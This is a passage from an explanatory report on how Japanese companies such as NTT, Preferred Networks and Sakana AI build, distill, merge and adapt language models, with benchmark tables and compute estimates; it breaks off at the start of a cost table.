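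NEC's president, Takayuki Morita, called NEC one of the few Japanese companies that can do everything "from building foundation models entirely from scratch" to running the finished systems. For cotomi, this should mean that NEC pretrained the model itself rather than starting from an existing one such as Llama. The chips and some of the training data may still have come from outside Japan. Outsiders cannot easily check whether NEC did the pretraining because cotomi's weights are closed, whereas researchers can examine an open model such as Sarashina2 for traces of another developer's weights.

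### NTT builds for one GPU

NTT had worked on natural language processing since 1980 and released its own version of BERT, an earlier kind of language model, in 2020, according to slides it prepared for a government meeting. It announced its tsuzumi model in November 2023 and started selling it on 25 March 2024. NTT named the model after a small Japanese hand drum that players tune with cords, because it wanted a model that was small and easy to adjust.

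NTT's first tsuzumi model had 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. NTT trained it from scratch on more than a trillion tokens of Japanese and English (Nishida, 2024, *tsuzumi*). Kyosuke Nishida, a senior researcher at NTT, hoped that many small specialised models would eventually work together on problems that one model could not solve.

NTT used its dictionaries and tools for analysing Japanese grammar to keep its tokeniser's output close to real words. An ordinary tokeniser merges characters that often appear together, even if the result cuts across words. NTT said its approach made the model faster and more accurate.

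NTT's president, Shimada (2024), reported that tsuzumi beat GPT-3.5 on Rakuda, a set of questions about Japan. The result was impressive for such a small model, but the focus on Japan gave tsuzumi an advantage, and GPT-3.5 was more than a year old when NTT started selling tsuzumi.

#### Adapters for a customer's own data

NTT designed the first tsuzumi so that customers could tune it cheaply with "adapters". An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that engineers train on the customer's data while leaving the original model unchanged. In a common version, they add the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, to a large matrix of weights *W*:

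new weights = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and eight columns, and *A* has eight rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, so a customer can do it on its own machines without sending confidential records to NTT. The customer can also keep one copy of the model and switch between adapters for different departments, such as legal and accounting.

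An adapter works well for teaching a model a format, a style or a narrow task. It is less suited to adding a lot of knowledge, so the original model's training still needs to cover some of the customer's field.

In March 2024, 37% of inquiries about tsuzumi came from organisations that wanted to train it on personal or highly confidential data in their own environment, and the other 63% were about general uses, according to NTT (2025). For general work, NTT also sells models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and it was the first company in Japan to distribute ChatGPT Enterprise. *AI For Quality Growthの実現へ tsuzumi 2のリリース* (Shimada, 2025) counts more than 1,800 orders for generative AI across the group by mid-2025. Because NTT, like SoftBank, makes money from foreign models as well as its own, this total is not a measure of tsuzumi's sales.

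### tsuzumi 2

NTT released tsuzumi 2 on 20 October 2025. According to *tsuzumi*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, the model has 28.6 billion parameters, four times as many as the first tsuzumi, and NTT trained it from scratch on more than 10 trillion tokens in several languages. Users can turn its step-by-step reasoning on for hard questions and off for quick answers.

NTT sized the model to fit on one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 57 gigabytes, which leaves about 23 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the text the model is working on. A 70-billion-parameter model like Sarashina mini would need at least two such GPUs. With the smaller model, a bank or town office that wants to keep a model on its own premises may need only one modest server instead of a much more expensive system.

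The model is small, but training it took a lot of computation. By the usual rule, the first tsuzumi took at least 4 × 10²² operations, slightly more than Fugaku-LLM. tsuzumi 2 took at least 1.7 × 10²⁴, about 40 times as many and three quarters of what NII used for its 33-billion-parameter model. NTT spent heavily on training to lower its customers' ongoing hardware costs.

NTT tested tsuzumi 2 on questions to an internal help desk for its financial systems. The test used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant documents and the model uses them to write an answer. NTT (2025) compared the model's share of correct answers with those of six other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and reported that tsuzumi 2 matched or beat leading outside models. The result is useful evidence for companies with similar help desks but much weaker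 evidence of general ability, because the search program supplies most of the facts and NTT marked the answers itself.

NTT also tuned tsuzumi 2 for the written part of Japan's second-grade financial planning exam, where the pass mark is 60%:

| Training examples | tsuzumi 2 | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 39% |
| 200 | 70% | 44% |
| 500 | 70% | 55% |
| 1,900 | 77% | 64% |

tsuzumi 2 passed after 200 examples, while Google's model needed 1,900. A customer may have only a few hundred good examples, so this is a practical advantage. But NTT had already given tsuzumi 2 extra financial knowledge, as its score without any examples suggests. Gemma 2 was also more than a year old, and Google had since released Gemma 3, which NTT used in its help-desk test.

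NTT's most ambitious comparison is between tsuzumi 2 and GPT-5 on Japanese MT-Bench. The technical article that reports it (NTT, 2025) describes tsuzumi 2 as approaching much larger models. The comparison covers only the first turn of each conversation, not the follow-up questions. MT-Bench was also too easy by then to separate the best models clearly. For example, LLM-jp's 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o on it but loses on two other tests.

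The main improvement since then came on 19 May 2026, when NTT (2026) added the ability to read charts, tables and forms as images and made the model better at working with numbers. The company claims world-class results for a model of this size on Japanese business documents. The update suits NTT's customers, many of whom keep important figures in scanned forms that a text-only model cannot use.

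NTT used open-weight models for a harder task, looking for security flaws in software without sending the code to an outside service. It announced the system on 16 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *NTT、ソースコードを外に出さず脆弱性を探すAI技術 解析の成功率48％を63％に* (2026) reports that NTT combined several open-weight models with a guide based on its own security research, and raised the success rate from 48% to 63%. The headline of INTERNET Watch's *NTT、フロンティアAIに迫る脆弱性発見能力を持つソブリン型サイバーセキュリティAI技術を開発* (2026) describes the result as close to leading AI models. tsuzumi 2 is not an open-weight model, so NTT presumably used other developers' models. Japanese banks had waited for Claude Mythos to do the same kind of work, and NTT made progress on it without training a large model of its own.

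### Does NTT invest in Noetra?

There is no public evidence that NTT has invested in Noetra. The founders' list of major participants includes no NTT company, but it names only 42 of the 44 investors, so NTT could be one of the other two. That seems unlikely, because the list includes much smaller companies and an investor as prominent as NTT would normally appear. Japan's three other mobile network operators are all represented, through SoftBank, KDDI Research and Rakuten.

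NTT has not explained its absence. It has its own language model and a large research budget, and may not want to strengthen a company that SoftBank helped found. It is also developing robot AI separately. On 11 November 2026 it announced a technique that predicts, before a robot moves, whether each of several possible movements would make a load collapse or fall, so that the robot can choose a safer one. NTT wants to use it for jobs such as loading airport baggage.

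Noetra would lose some useful experience if NTT stayed out. NTT is one of the few Japanese companies that have pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens. It has also built a model small enough to run on a single GPU, which many factories will need beside the production line.

### What SoftBank and NEC bring to Noetra

SoftBank's most direct contribution is its managers. Tamba leads Noetra, and Ijiri, who still headed SB Intuitions in September 2026, directs FRONTia's research on vision and 3D. Ijiri's earlier jobs at the industrial automation company Omron and the internet company LINE are useful preparation for a project that needs both factory knowledge and AI research.

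SB Intuitions has also used two methods that Noetra may need. It has expanded a dense model into a much larger mixture of experts, which could help a new company build a large model quickly. It has also used a large model to produce training data for a smaller one. METI and NEDO want Noetra's model to produce such data for other Japanese developers by March 2029.

SoftBank has also promised to provide infrastructure, so its GPUs are an obvious choice until Noetra's own computing centre opens. If Noetra pays to use them, some of FRONTia's money will be spent on using machines that METI has already helped SoftBank buy.

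In July 2026 SoftBank also opened a trial version of GaranAI, a platform that supplies AI developers with training data from newspapers and entertainment companies. ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクがAI学習向けデータ基盤「GaranAI」のベータ版を提供開始、共同通信や産経新聞などがデータ提供* (2026) names Kyodo News and the Sankei newspaper among the suppliers, and reports that the full service is expected in January 2027 or later. That is probably too late to make much difference to Noetra's first model, which is due by March.

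SB Intuitions' robot research is closer to Noetra's final goal. In September 2026 it won GENIAC support for a model that controls two-armed robots on production lines, according to SB Intuitions' *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026). The company plans to train the model on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data and use reinforcement learning to make the robots faster. A separate model will predict failures so that a person can take over remotely. SB Intuitions expects to need less data this way, because the robot does not have to learn every rare situation. Under GENIAC's rules, however, the results will belong to SB Intuitions, which plans to sell the system itself.

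NEC brings experience in making models fast enough for business software and connecting them to other systems, which is relevant because Noetra's first model is supposed to power agents. NEC also plans to build specialised models on Noetra's and sell them, much as it planned in 2023 to turn its own model into products for each industry. If Noetra's model is good enough, NEC could stop paying for general pretraining and concentrate on the work its customers see.

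SoftBank and NEC both have products that Noetra's model could replace. Noetra's founders, including these two companies, have promised engineers, expertise and infrastructure, but in their July announcement they did not offer the weights or training data of SoftBank's Sarashina or NEC's cotomi. Without these, Noetra would have to repeat work that SoftBank and NEC have already paid for.

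## How did Preferred Networks train its models with less computing power?

Preferred Networks, whose engineers lead model development at Noetra, built a 100-billion-parameter model in 2024. A year later, it had an 8-billion-parameter model that did about as well on several Japanese tests. The company used language models to write some of the training text and made the small model by cutting down a larger one.

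In 2022, Preferred Networks thought language models needed too much computing power to be a realistic business. It changed its mind in 2023 after learning that the government was planning GENIAC, according to two of its engineers in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025).

### What became of the trillion-parameter model?

The title of Preferred Networks' first GENIAC project refers to a large multimodal model of "100B/1T" parameters. According to NEDO's project sheet, the company's subsidiary Preferred Elements planned to build a 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and sound, but only to test pretraining for a 1-trillion-parameter language model. It planned to publish only the smaller model's weights.

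*PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) gives no results for a trillion-parameter model, and Preferred Networks does not appear to have released one by early December 2026, though it may have run a short test in private. Other teams at the company did connect PLaMo-100B to image and speech components.

Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. Each Nvidia H100 sustained about 540 trillion operations a second, so the run needed around 620,000 GPU-hours, or 50 days on 512 GPUs. A dense trillion-parameter model was out of reach because it would have needed ten times as long on the same text. The engineers told GENIAC that they had only one chance to train even PLaMo-100B. Development began in February 2024 and pretraining finished in May, according to *Post-training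 completed for PLaMo-100B, a proprietary LLM with 100 billion parameters* (Nakago, 2024).

The engineers used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic because the H100 handles them faster than 16-bit ones. When they did this in the final layer, which scores every possible next token, the model did poorly on tests even though its prediction error during training looked almost normal. Smaller experiments suggested that this layer was the cause, so they switched it to 16 bits.

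After post-training, PLaMo-100B beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 by 0.738 to 0.722 on Jaster, a collection of mostly short-answer Japanese tests. It was much weaker in mathematics and scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on Japanese MT-Bench. It was also expensive to use because its weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. For its second GENIAC project, Preferred Networks wanted to match PLaMo-100B's performance at less than a tenth of the running cost.

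### Writing training text with other models

Good Japanese text was scarce. For PLaMo-100B, the company had already processed 20 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to get about 460 billion Japanese tokens. For the next series, PLaMo 2, it generated about 100 billion tokens of new text in Japanese and English, which the engineers estimated to be 50 times the size of Japanese Wikipedia. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the method used to generate this text.

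| Material | What the company did | Model it used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Translated good English text, and rewrote Japanese Wikipedia in other styles or as questions and answers | PLaMo-100B |
| Programs | Added comments to code, or had a model describe a program in words and write a new one from the description | Unnamed language models |
| Mathematics | Generated new problems from existing ones, then solutions with the reasoning written out | Mainly Microsoft's Phi-3.5 |
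| Conversations for post-training | Generated new answers to real users' requests | An unnamed model with a permissive licence |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Scored several answers to the same request and kept the best and the worst | Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, as the judge |

Foreign models generated most of the synthetic mathematics and evaluated many of the answers, although Preferred Networks trained PLaMo 2's weights itself. Like LLM-jp, it was careful about licences. It deleted ChatGPT's answers from a public set of conversations and kept only the users' requests. It also filtered another public collection to remove examples generated by Llama 3 or Qwen2.5-72B.

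Rewriting an article gives the model more chances to learn the facts in it and shows how to use them in an answer. Translation also adds facts that are missing from the Japanese text. The model could learn a lot about America this way and forget facts about Japan, but tests showed little sign of this. On exam questions about Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history, the finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.87, compared with 0.85 for PLaMo-100B.

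PLaMo-100B also helped to select web pages, as Qwen3-32B did for LLM-jp, so the expensive 2024 training run was still useful after a successor had replaced the model.

### From 8 billion parameters to 31 billion and back

The company had planned a mixture-of-experts model with up to 30 billion parameters. While training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, it found that the model had already passed the project's targets, and agreed with NEDO to aim for a small dense model instead. Producing the final version took three more steps.

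The company first reused weights from a smaller model it had already trained, instead of starting the larger model with random numbers. The larger model has bigger matrices and usually more layers, so engineers have to fill the extra space, for example by repeating the smaller model's weights. In the company's trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, prediction error fell faster than from a random start and stayed lower. The advantage often fades in very long training runs and can become a handicap, but Preferred Networks expected to gain overall because long runs are so expensive. Like SoftBank's Sarashina2-8x70B, the 31-billion-parameter model still counts as trained from scratch.

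The company then pruned the 31-billion-parameter model to 8 billion parameters. Pruning removes the less important parts of a trained model. The company followed Nvidia's Minitron method, which removes whole rows, columns or layers, so the result is an ordinary smaller model that runs on the usual software.

Pruning damages a model, so the company retrained the small one by distillation, with the 31-billion-parameter model as teacher. For each token of text, the training program compared the probabilities from the two models:

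loss = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a possible next token and *q* is the small model's. The loss is zero when the two match. Using all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have taken too much memory, so the company used only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens. It found in early tests that this made little difference.

Distillation used 500 billion tokens. Training the small model required 6 × 8 billion × 500 billion, or 2.4 × 10²², operations. The teacher only made predictions, which takes two operations per parameter per token, but it was so much larger that it added another 3.1 × 10²² operations.

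| Model | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Knowledge (JMMLU) | Writing Japanese (pfgen-bench) | Programming (JHumanEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLaMo-100B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.575 | 0.747 | 0.268 |
| 8B, trained directly | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.572 | 0.753 | 0.463 |
| 31B | 2 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.672 | 0.817 | 0.488 |
| 8B, pruned and distilled | 0.5 trillion | 5.5 × 10²² | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.372 |

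These scores are from before post-training. The directly trained 8-billion-parameter model matched PLaMo-100B, so better data and three times as many tokens account for most of the progress. Pruning and distillation then improved the model's knowledge considerably, but made it slightly worse at writing Japanese and clearly worse at programming.

One table in the technical report swaps the JMMLU scores of the 31-billion-parameter model and the pruned model, and the text beside it wrongly describes the pruned model as better. The pruned model scored 0.635 in the report's main results, consistent with the 0.63 in NEDO's summary.

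The pruned model took less than a fifth of the computing that the directly trained one did, but that excludes training its 31-billion-parameter teacher. With the teacher included, the total is 4.3 × 10²³ operations, about 50% more than training the small model directly. The method saves computing for a developer that wants both sizes, since training them separately would take 6.6 × 10²³. NEDO's diagram suggests that the teacher itself started from the earlier small model. In that case, all three runs together took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 60% of what PLaMo-100B took.

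NEDO's summary compares the 8-billion-parameter model mainly with the company's own older models. PLaMo Prime is the commercial version of PLaMo-100B.

| Test | PLaMo 2, 8B | Comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JMMLU | 0.63 | 0.57 (PLaMo-100B) |
| JHumanEval | 0.70, with a debugger | 0.6 (Llama 3 Swallow 70B) |
| Jaster, no examples | 0.57 | 0.57 (PLaMo Prime) |
| Jaster, four examples | 0.63 | 0.61 (PLaMo Prime) |
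| Japanese MT-Bench | 7.0 | 6.4 (PLaMo Prime) |

The model achieved its programming score with a debugger, which presumably let it find and correct its mistakes. Without one, the same model scored 0.372 in the technical report, far below the Swallow model that the project was supposed to beat. The other rows support the company's main claim, that it could match its 2024 model with one about a twelfth of the size, but they do not compare either model with the best foreign ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 0.714 on JMMLU.

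### Saving memory on long documents

Preferred Networks also tried to make PLaMo 2 process long documents with fewer computing resources. Most language models store some numbers for every earlier token, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. PLaMo 2 instead combines Mamba, which compresses all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, with sliding-window attention, which directly uses only the latest 2,048 tokens.

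The short attention window saved memory but left the model bad at finding details in long text. When asked for one number from a long phone book, the company's smallest model failed if the entry was more than 2,048 tokens back. The engineers widened the window to 32,000 tokens and continued pretraining. Results improved after about a billion tokens, a tiny addition to the original training, but the wider window used more memory, which gave up part of the saving. PLaMo 3 mixes sliding windows with layers of ordinary attention.

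Storing most weights less precisely, at 4 bits instead of 16, was an easier improvement. It shrank the 31-billion-parameter model from 63 gigabytes to 17 and barely changed its scores.

### PLaMo 3 needed a bigger teacher

For PLaMo 3, Preferred Networks worked with NICT, the state's communications research institute. *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*, the company's description published with the weights, says it distilled the 31-billion-parameter model from one with 120 billion parameters. The larger model trained on 3 trillion tokens, 31% of them Japanese.

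If the teacher is dense, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as PLaMo-100B and about as many as NII's largest runs. Distilling it into the 31-billion-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens would have added 6.4 × 10²³. Preferred Networks therefore still needs a lot of computing power to train large models, but it has found a way to get several useful products out of each one.

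Outside the company, NICT trained a 208-billion-parameter model from scratch on some of the synthetic text and its own very large collection of Japanese web pages, according to its project summary for ABCI. Preferred Networks released a test version of its commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, in March 2026. The full release, with a reasoning mode, followed on 22 June, as Morishige (2026) reports in *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*.

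### Translation as a task for a small developer

The first PLaMo Translate, which the government chose for Gennai, was developed from the pruned 8-billion-parameter model. Its successor, PLaMo 3 Translate, went on sale in October 2026. It has 31 billion parameters and supports 53 languages, up from two. The company says the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on average across four translation tests (Yang, 2026, *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型*). It costs 14 yen per 100,000 characters of input.

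On 5 November the company published the weights of PLaMo 3 Translate in four sizes, from 0.8 billion to 31 billion parameters. Preferred Networks' *翻訳特化モデル「PLaMo 3 Translate」をオープンウェイトで公開しました* (2026) reports that even the smallest scored higher than two foreign translation models, Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's Hy-MT2. In a demonstration, the smallest model ran on a phone in flight mode. Companies with more than 1 billion yen in annual revenue need a paid licence.

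Preferred Networks ran these comparisons itself, and those for the open weights include tests of its own design. But a small developer could plausibly do well in translation. A translation model gets most of the facts it needs from the source text, so it can manage with fewer parameters. PLaMo 2's results give some support for this. On one translation test, the pruned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.905 and its teacher 0.907, a much smaller gap than on JMMLU. Programs can also grade translations automatically. When Preferred Networks translated conversations for PLaMo 2's training, it generated 16 versions of each and kept the one that such a program scored highest.

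However, training a model for a narrow task does not guarantee the best results. Four days later, the company announced PLaMo 3.0 Fin, an 8-billion-parameter model for finance. Further training on mostly Japanese financial data raised its average score on a finance test from 48.0 to 55.8, according to FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026). It scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (43.0) but lower than Qwen3.5-9B (60.1), a general model of similar size. It beat Qwen by 14 points on questions from the exam for Japanese securities salespeople, where local rules matter most.

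Preferred Networks also relied slightly less on foreign chips for PLaMo 3.0 Fin. It ran the supervised fine-tuning on its own MN-Core 2 processors, but still used Nvidia's H100 for continued pretraining and preference training.

### What this means for Noetra

Daisuke Okanohara, who leads model development at Noetra, helped manage both PLaMo-100B and PLaMo 2. Daisuke Tanaka, now on loan to Noetra, helped manage PLaMo 2.

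Noetra will have more computing power than Preferred Networks had, but its customers will need models of many sizes. In PLaMo 2, adding a distilled 8-billion-parameter model took only 15% more computing than training the 31-billion-parameter model alone. Noetra could also start each larger model from the weights of a smaller one, which would help it deliver new weights to METI every year, as it must. And its model could generate the synthetic data that other developers are due to receive, much as PLaMo-100B did for PLaMo 2.

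If Noetra used PLaMo to write training text under the public licence, the resulting model would count as a derivative, so it would need "PLaMo" in its name and have to remain under the same conditions. Preferred Networks was careful to avoid this kind of restriction in other developers' models. As an investor in Noetra, it has reason to grant better terms, but they would have to be compatible with NEDO's ownership of the results.

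The method will be hardest to apply to robots. A language model can rewrite an encyclopedia article in ten ways, but it cannot infer from text how hard a gripper should squeeze a part that nobody has measured. Preferred Networks' engineers know this problem from working on physical systems, including a mobile robot called Kachaka and controls for oil refineries. They will still need recordings from real machines, or simulations accurate enough to replace them, before a large model can produce reliable training data about movement for a small one.

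## Which Japanese models are built on foreign ones?

SoftBank, NEC, NTT and Preferred Networks trained their main models from scratch. Many other Japanese developers start from a model that a foreign company has already trained, which costs far less. Most name the foreign model. Rakuten did not, and outsiders identified the foreign model from the files of Rakuten's model.

| Japanese model | Foreign base | What the Japanese developer did | Where the base appears |
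| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakana Namazu | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, China) | Post-training | Sakana AI's announcement |
| Sakana Fugu | A changing pool of models from several companies | Trained a model that gives work to the others | Sakana AI's and Nvidia's announcements |
| Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | Llama 3.1 (Meta, United States) | Continued pretraining and post-training | The model's name |
| Qwen3 Swallow | Qwen3 (Alibaba, China) | Continued pretraining and post-training | The project's website and the model's name |
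| Takane | Command R+ (Cohere, Canada) | Further training in Japanese, together with Cohere | The two companies' announcements |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Almost certainly a version of DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Further training on Rakuten's data | The model's files |

### How Sakana AI merged models in 2024

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that has since invested in Noetra, first attracted attention by merging existing models into new ones. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) set out to build a model that could solve mathematical problems in Japanese. They started with one model that was good at Japanese, Shisa Gamma 7B, and two that were good at mathematics in English, WizardMath 7B and Abel 7B. Other developers had made all three by further training the same French model, Mistral 7B, so each parameter in one model had a counterpart in the others.

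The merging program worked in five steps:

1. It subtracted Mistral's weights from each parent's. The differences record what the parent's later training changed.
2. It set a random share of these differences to zero and enlarged the rest to compensate. If it dropped half of them, for example, it doubled the others.
3. It resolved conflicts. If the parents had changed a parameter by +0.06, +0.04 and −0.03, the increases outweighed the decrease, so the program ignored the −0.03.
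4. It multiplied each parent's remaining differences by a number that set the parent's influence, then combined them with Mistral's weights.
5. It tested the merged model and used the score to choose better settings for the next attempt.

The result depended on only six settings. For each of the three parents, one set how many differences to keep and the other set how much influence to give them. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 combinations, testing nine at a time on 1,069 problems and choosing the next nine from near the most successful ones. The researchers then tested the best model on 250 other problems.

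They also tried a second method, which left the weights unchanged and altered the route that tokens take through the layers. A token could pass from a layer of one parent model to a layer of another. The algorithm chose which layers to include and how much to scale the numbers passing between them.

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | Average of nine Japanese tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 55.7 |
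| Shisa Gamma 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | not given |

The scoring rule explains part of the jump from 30% to 52%. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The mathematical parents were weak in Japanese and the Japanese parent was weak at mathematics, so all three did badly on a test that needed both. However, the merged model also solved some problems that none of its parents had solved.

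Merging took little computation. If each answer took about 300 tokens, all the tests together needed about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a thousandth of what it takes to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. But merging relied on training that had already been done. Shisa Gamma, one of the parent models, came from a version of Mistral that had been further trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Merging can combine what the parent models learned, but it cannot add facts that were missing from all of them.

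Researchers have since found more efficient ways to search for good settings. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a method called Bayesian optimisation gives competitive results with far fewer tests when there are only a few settings to tune. Sakana AI does not describe either of its main 2026 products as a merged model.

### Namazu, a Chinese model adapted to Japanese

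Sakana AI built Namazu on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6. The company used its own data to adapt the model to Japanese and Japanese business, gave it tools for web search and running code, and tuned it to refuse fewer questions on certain topics and give less biased answers. Sakana AI calls this work post-training in an offer to start-ups. Namazu runs in Sakana AI's chat service, and other companies can call it from their own software.

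Sakana AI reports that Namazu kept Kimi's strength in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and beat Kimi on three tests related to Japan. Preferred Networks designed one, which measures how well a model follows instructions in Japanese. Sakana AI wrote the other two. One covers translation with Japanese names and polite forms. The other, FairPoliticsQA, checks whether answers stay neutral or lean towards one country's values. Namazu scored 56.3% on it, compared with 34.1% for Kimi.

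Sakana AI presents this gain as evidence that Namazu makes better use of knowledge about Japan. A neutrality test is weak evidence for that, because a model might improve by answering questions it used to refuse. The result suggests that a developer can change a foreign model's political behaviour without training a new one. But Namazu still fell short on almost 44% of the test, and a test can only detect the biases its designers thought of.

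Namazu's developers also depend on Moonshot's choice of model size. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. To move Namazu to this newer model, Sakana AI would have to repeat its tuning and pay for much more hardware.

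With GENIAC's support, Sakana AI now plans to go beyond post-training. According to NEDO, it wants to be the first in Japan to do both continued pretraining and post-training on a model with about a trillion parameters. It hopes to match the world's leading models at research that takes a person hours or days, and will test the results in a chat service with Japanese speakers.

Memory is likely to be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A trillion parameters would therefore need about 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 such GPUs, not counting the memory needed to process the training text.

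### Fugu, a model that delegates

Fugu is a language model that Sakana AI trained to delegate work to other models. Customers send it requests as they would to an ordinary model. It can answer easy requests itself. For harder ones, it chooses models from a pool, gives each a task, checks their work and combines it into one answer. It can also call copies of itself. For a programming job, it might have one model plan the work, another write the code and a third look for mistakes.

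Most of the ability comes from the pool. An early version of Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* page compares two test versions with three American models:

| Test | Best of the three American models | Fugu Mini | Fugu Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.4 (Gemini 3.1) | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 92.4 (Opus 4.6) | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 53.4 (Opus 4.6) | 51.3 | 54.2 |

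Fugu Ultra scored highest on all three tests, but by less than one point on each. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a lead of 0.7 points is one or two questions. The smaller version scored below the best single model on every test. A customer who already knew which model was best for a task would have gained little from Fugu, but many customers do not know, and the best model changes every few months.

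Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that this later version gained up to 7.9 points from the addition of newer models. It also reports better results than Anthropic's Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks, although Fable 5 was not in the pool. This is the best evidence that delegation can achieve more than choosing one good model. It is unclear how much Sakana AI's own training contributes because, according to *Fugu blends models task by task*, the company has not disclosed its recipes, data or parameter counts.

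Sakana AI sells Fugu partly as protection against foreign restrictions. In its *Sakana Fugu* announcement, the company promised leading performance "without the risk of export controls". It launched the commercial version around the time of the American order of June 2026. If one supplier withdraws, Fugu can send requests to another.

The promise is too strong, because an order covering all American suppliers could remove most of the pool at once. Fugu would then be only as good as the remaining models, such as Chinese models or ones whose weights Sakana AI held itself. At launch, Sakana AI planned to add open models and models of its own. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it was working with Sakana AI to add NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models, which would be harder for a government to switch off.

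Delegation can also send confidential data to several foreign companies instead of one. For this reason, Sakana AI lets users of the standard Fugu exclude particular models, but each exclusion leaves fewer models available.

### Continued pretraining at ELYZA and Swallow

ELYZA, a Tokyo developer that works with the telecommunications company KDDI, and the Swallow project both train foreign open-weight models on large amounts of Japanese text. Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B has its base model in its name, as Llama's licence requires. According to METI, ELYZA planned in GENIAC's first cycle to combine models into a mixture of experts, train it on material specific to Japan and use feedback to reduce invented facts. The plan does not specify a base model.

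Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST built Swallow first on Llama 2, then on later Llama models, and more recently on Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each time, they could start from a better base model without paying to train it.

Before continued pretraining, a model has already learned grammar, reasoning and a great deal of general knowledge, so it can use the new text mostly to learn Japanese. Developers usually mix in some English, mathematics and code because the new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

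Akiba and colleagues' comparison of models includes Llama 2 70B and the version that Swallow's developers made from it:

| Test in Japanese | Llama 2 70B | Swallow 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of nine tasks | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Common-sense questions | 80.2 | 95.3 |
| Quiz questions | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics, with examples in the prompt | 30.4 | 45.2 |
| Mathematics, without examples | 18.0 | 13.6 |

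The large gains are in knowledge, as one would expect from training on more Japanese text. In mathematics, Swallow did much better when the prompt contained examples and somewhat worse when it did not, so the training may have improved its ability while making it less reliable at following instructions without examples. Swallow's developers found in a 2024 paper that scores in Japanese kept rising up to 100 billion tokens of further training, so more training might raise them further.

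Training on Japanese text is not enough to make a model good at mathematics. In the same table, Swallow 70B scored 13.6 on mathematics without examples, while Sakana AI's merged model, a tenth of its size, scored 52.0. The difference came from specialised training in mathematics, all of which the merged model inherited from the models it combined.

Swallow LLM (2026) acknowledges that its developers prioritized Japanese over English and could still improve their recipe. For Qwen3 Swallow, they were also limited to the weights Alibaba had released. Alibaba had published a pre-post-training version of its 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which is the natural starting point for continued pretraining. It had published only the post-trained version of its 32-billion-parameter dense model, so Swallow's developers had to continue pretraining a model that had already learned to follow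 instructions.

Some developers skip continued pretraining. *Shisa V2 405B* used only post-training on Llama 3.1 405B, on the grounds that continued pretraining was too costly for what it added. It reports results close to GPT-4o's in Japanese. Post-training the 405B model still took more than 50 times as much computing as post-training the same team's 70-billion-parameter model.

### What adaptation costs

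The usual compute rule gives a rough comparison for a dense model with 70 billion parameters. The last column assumes each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Method | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
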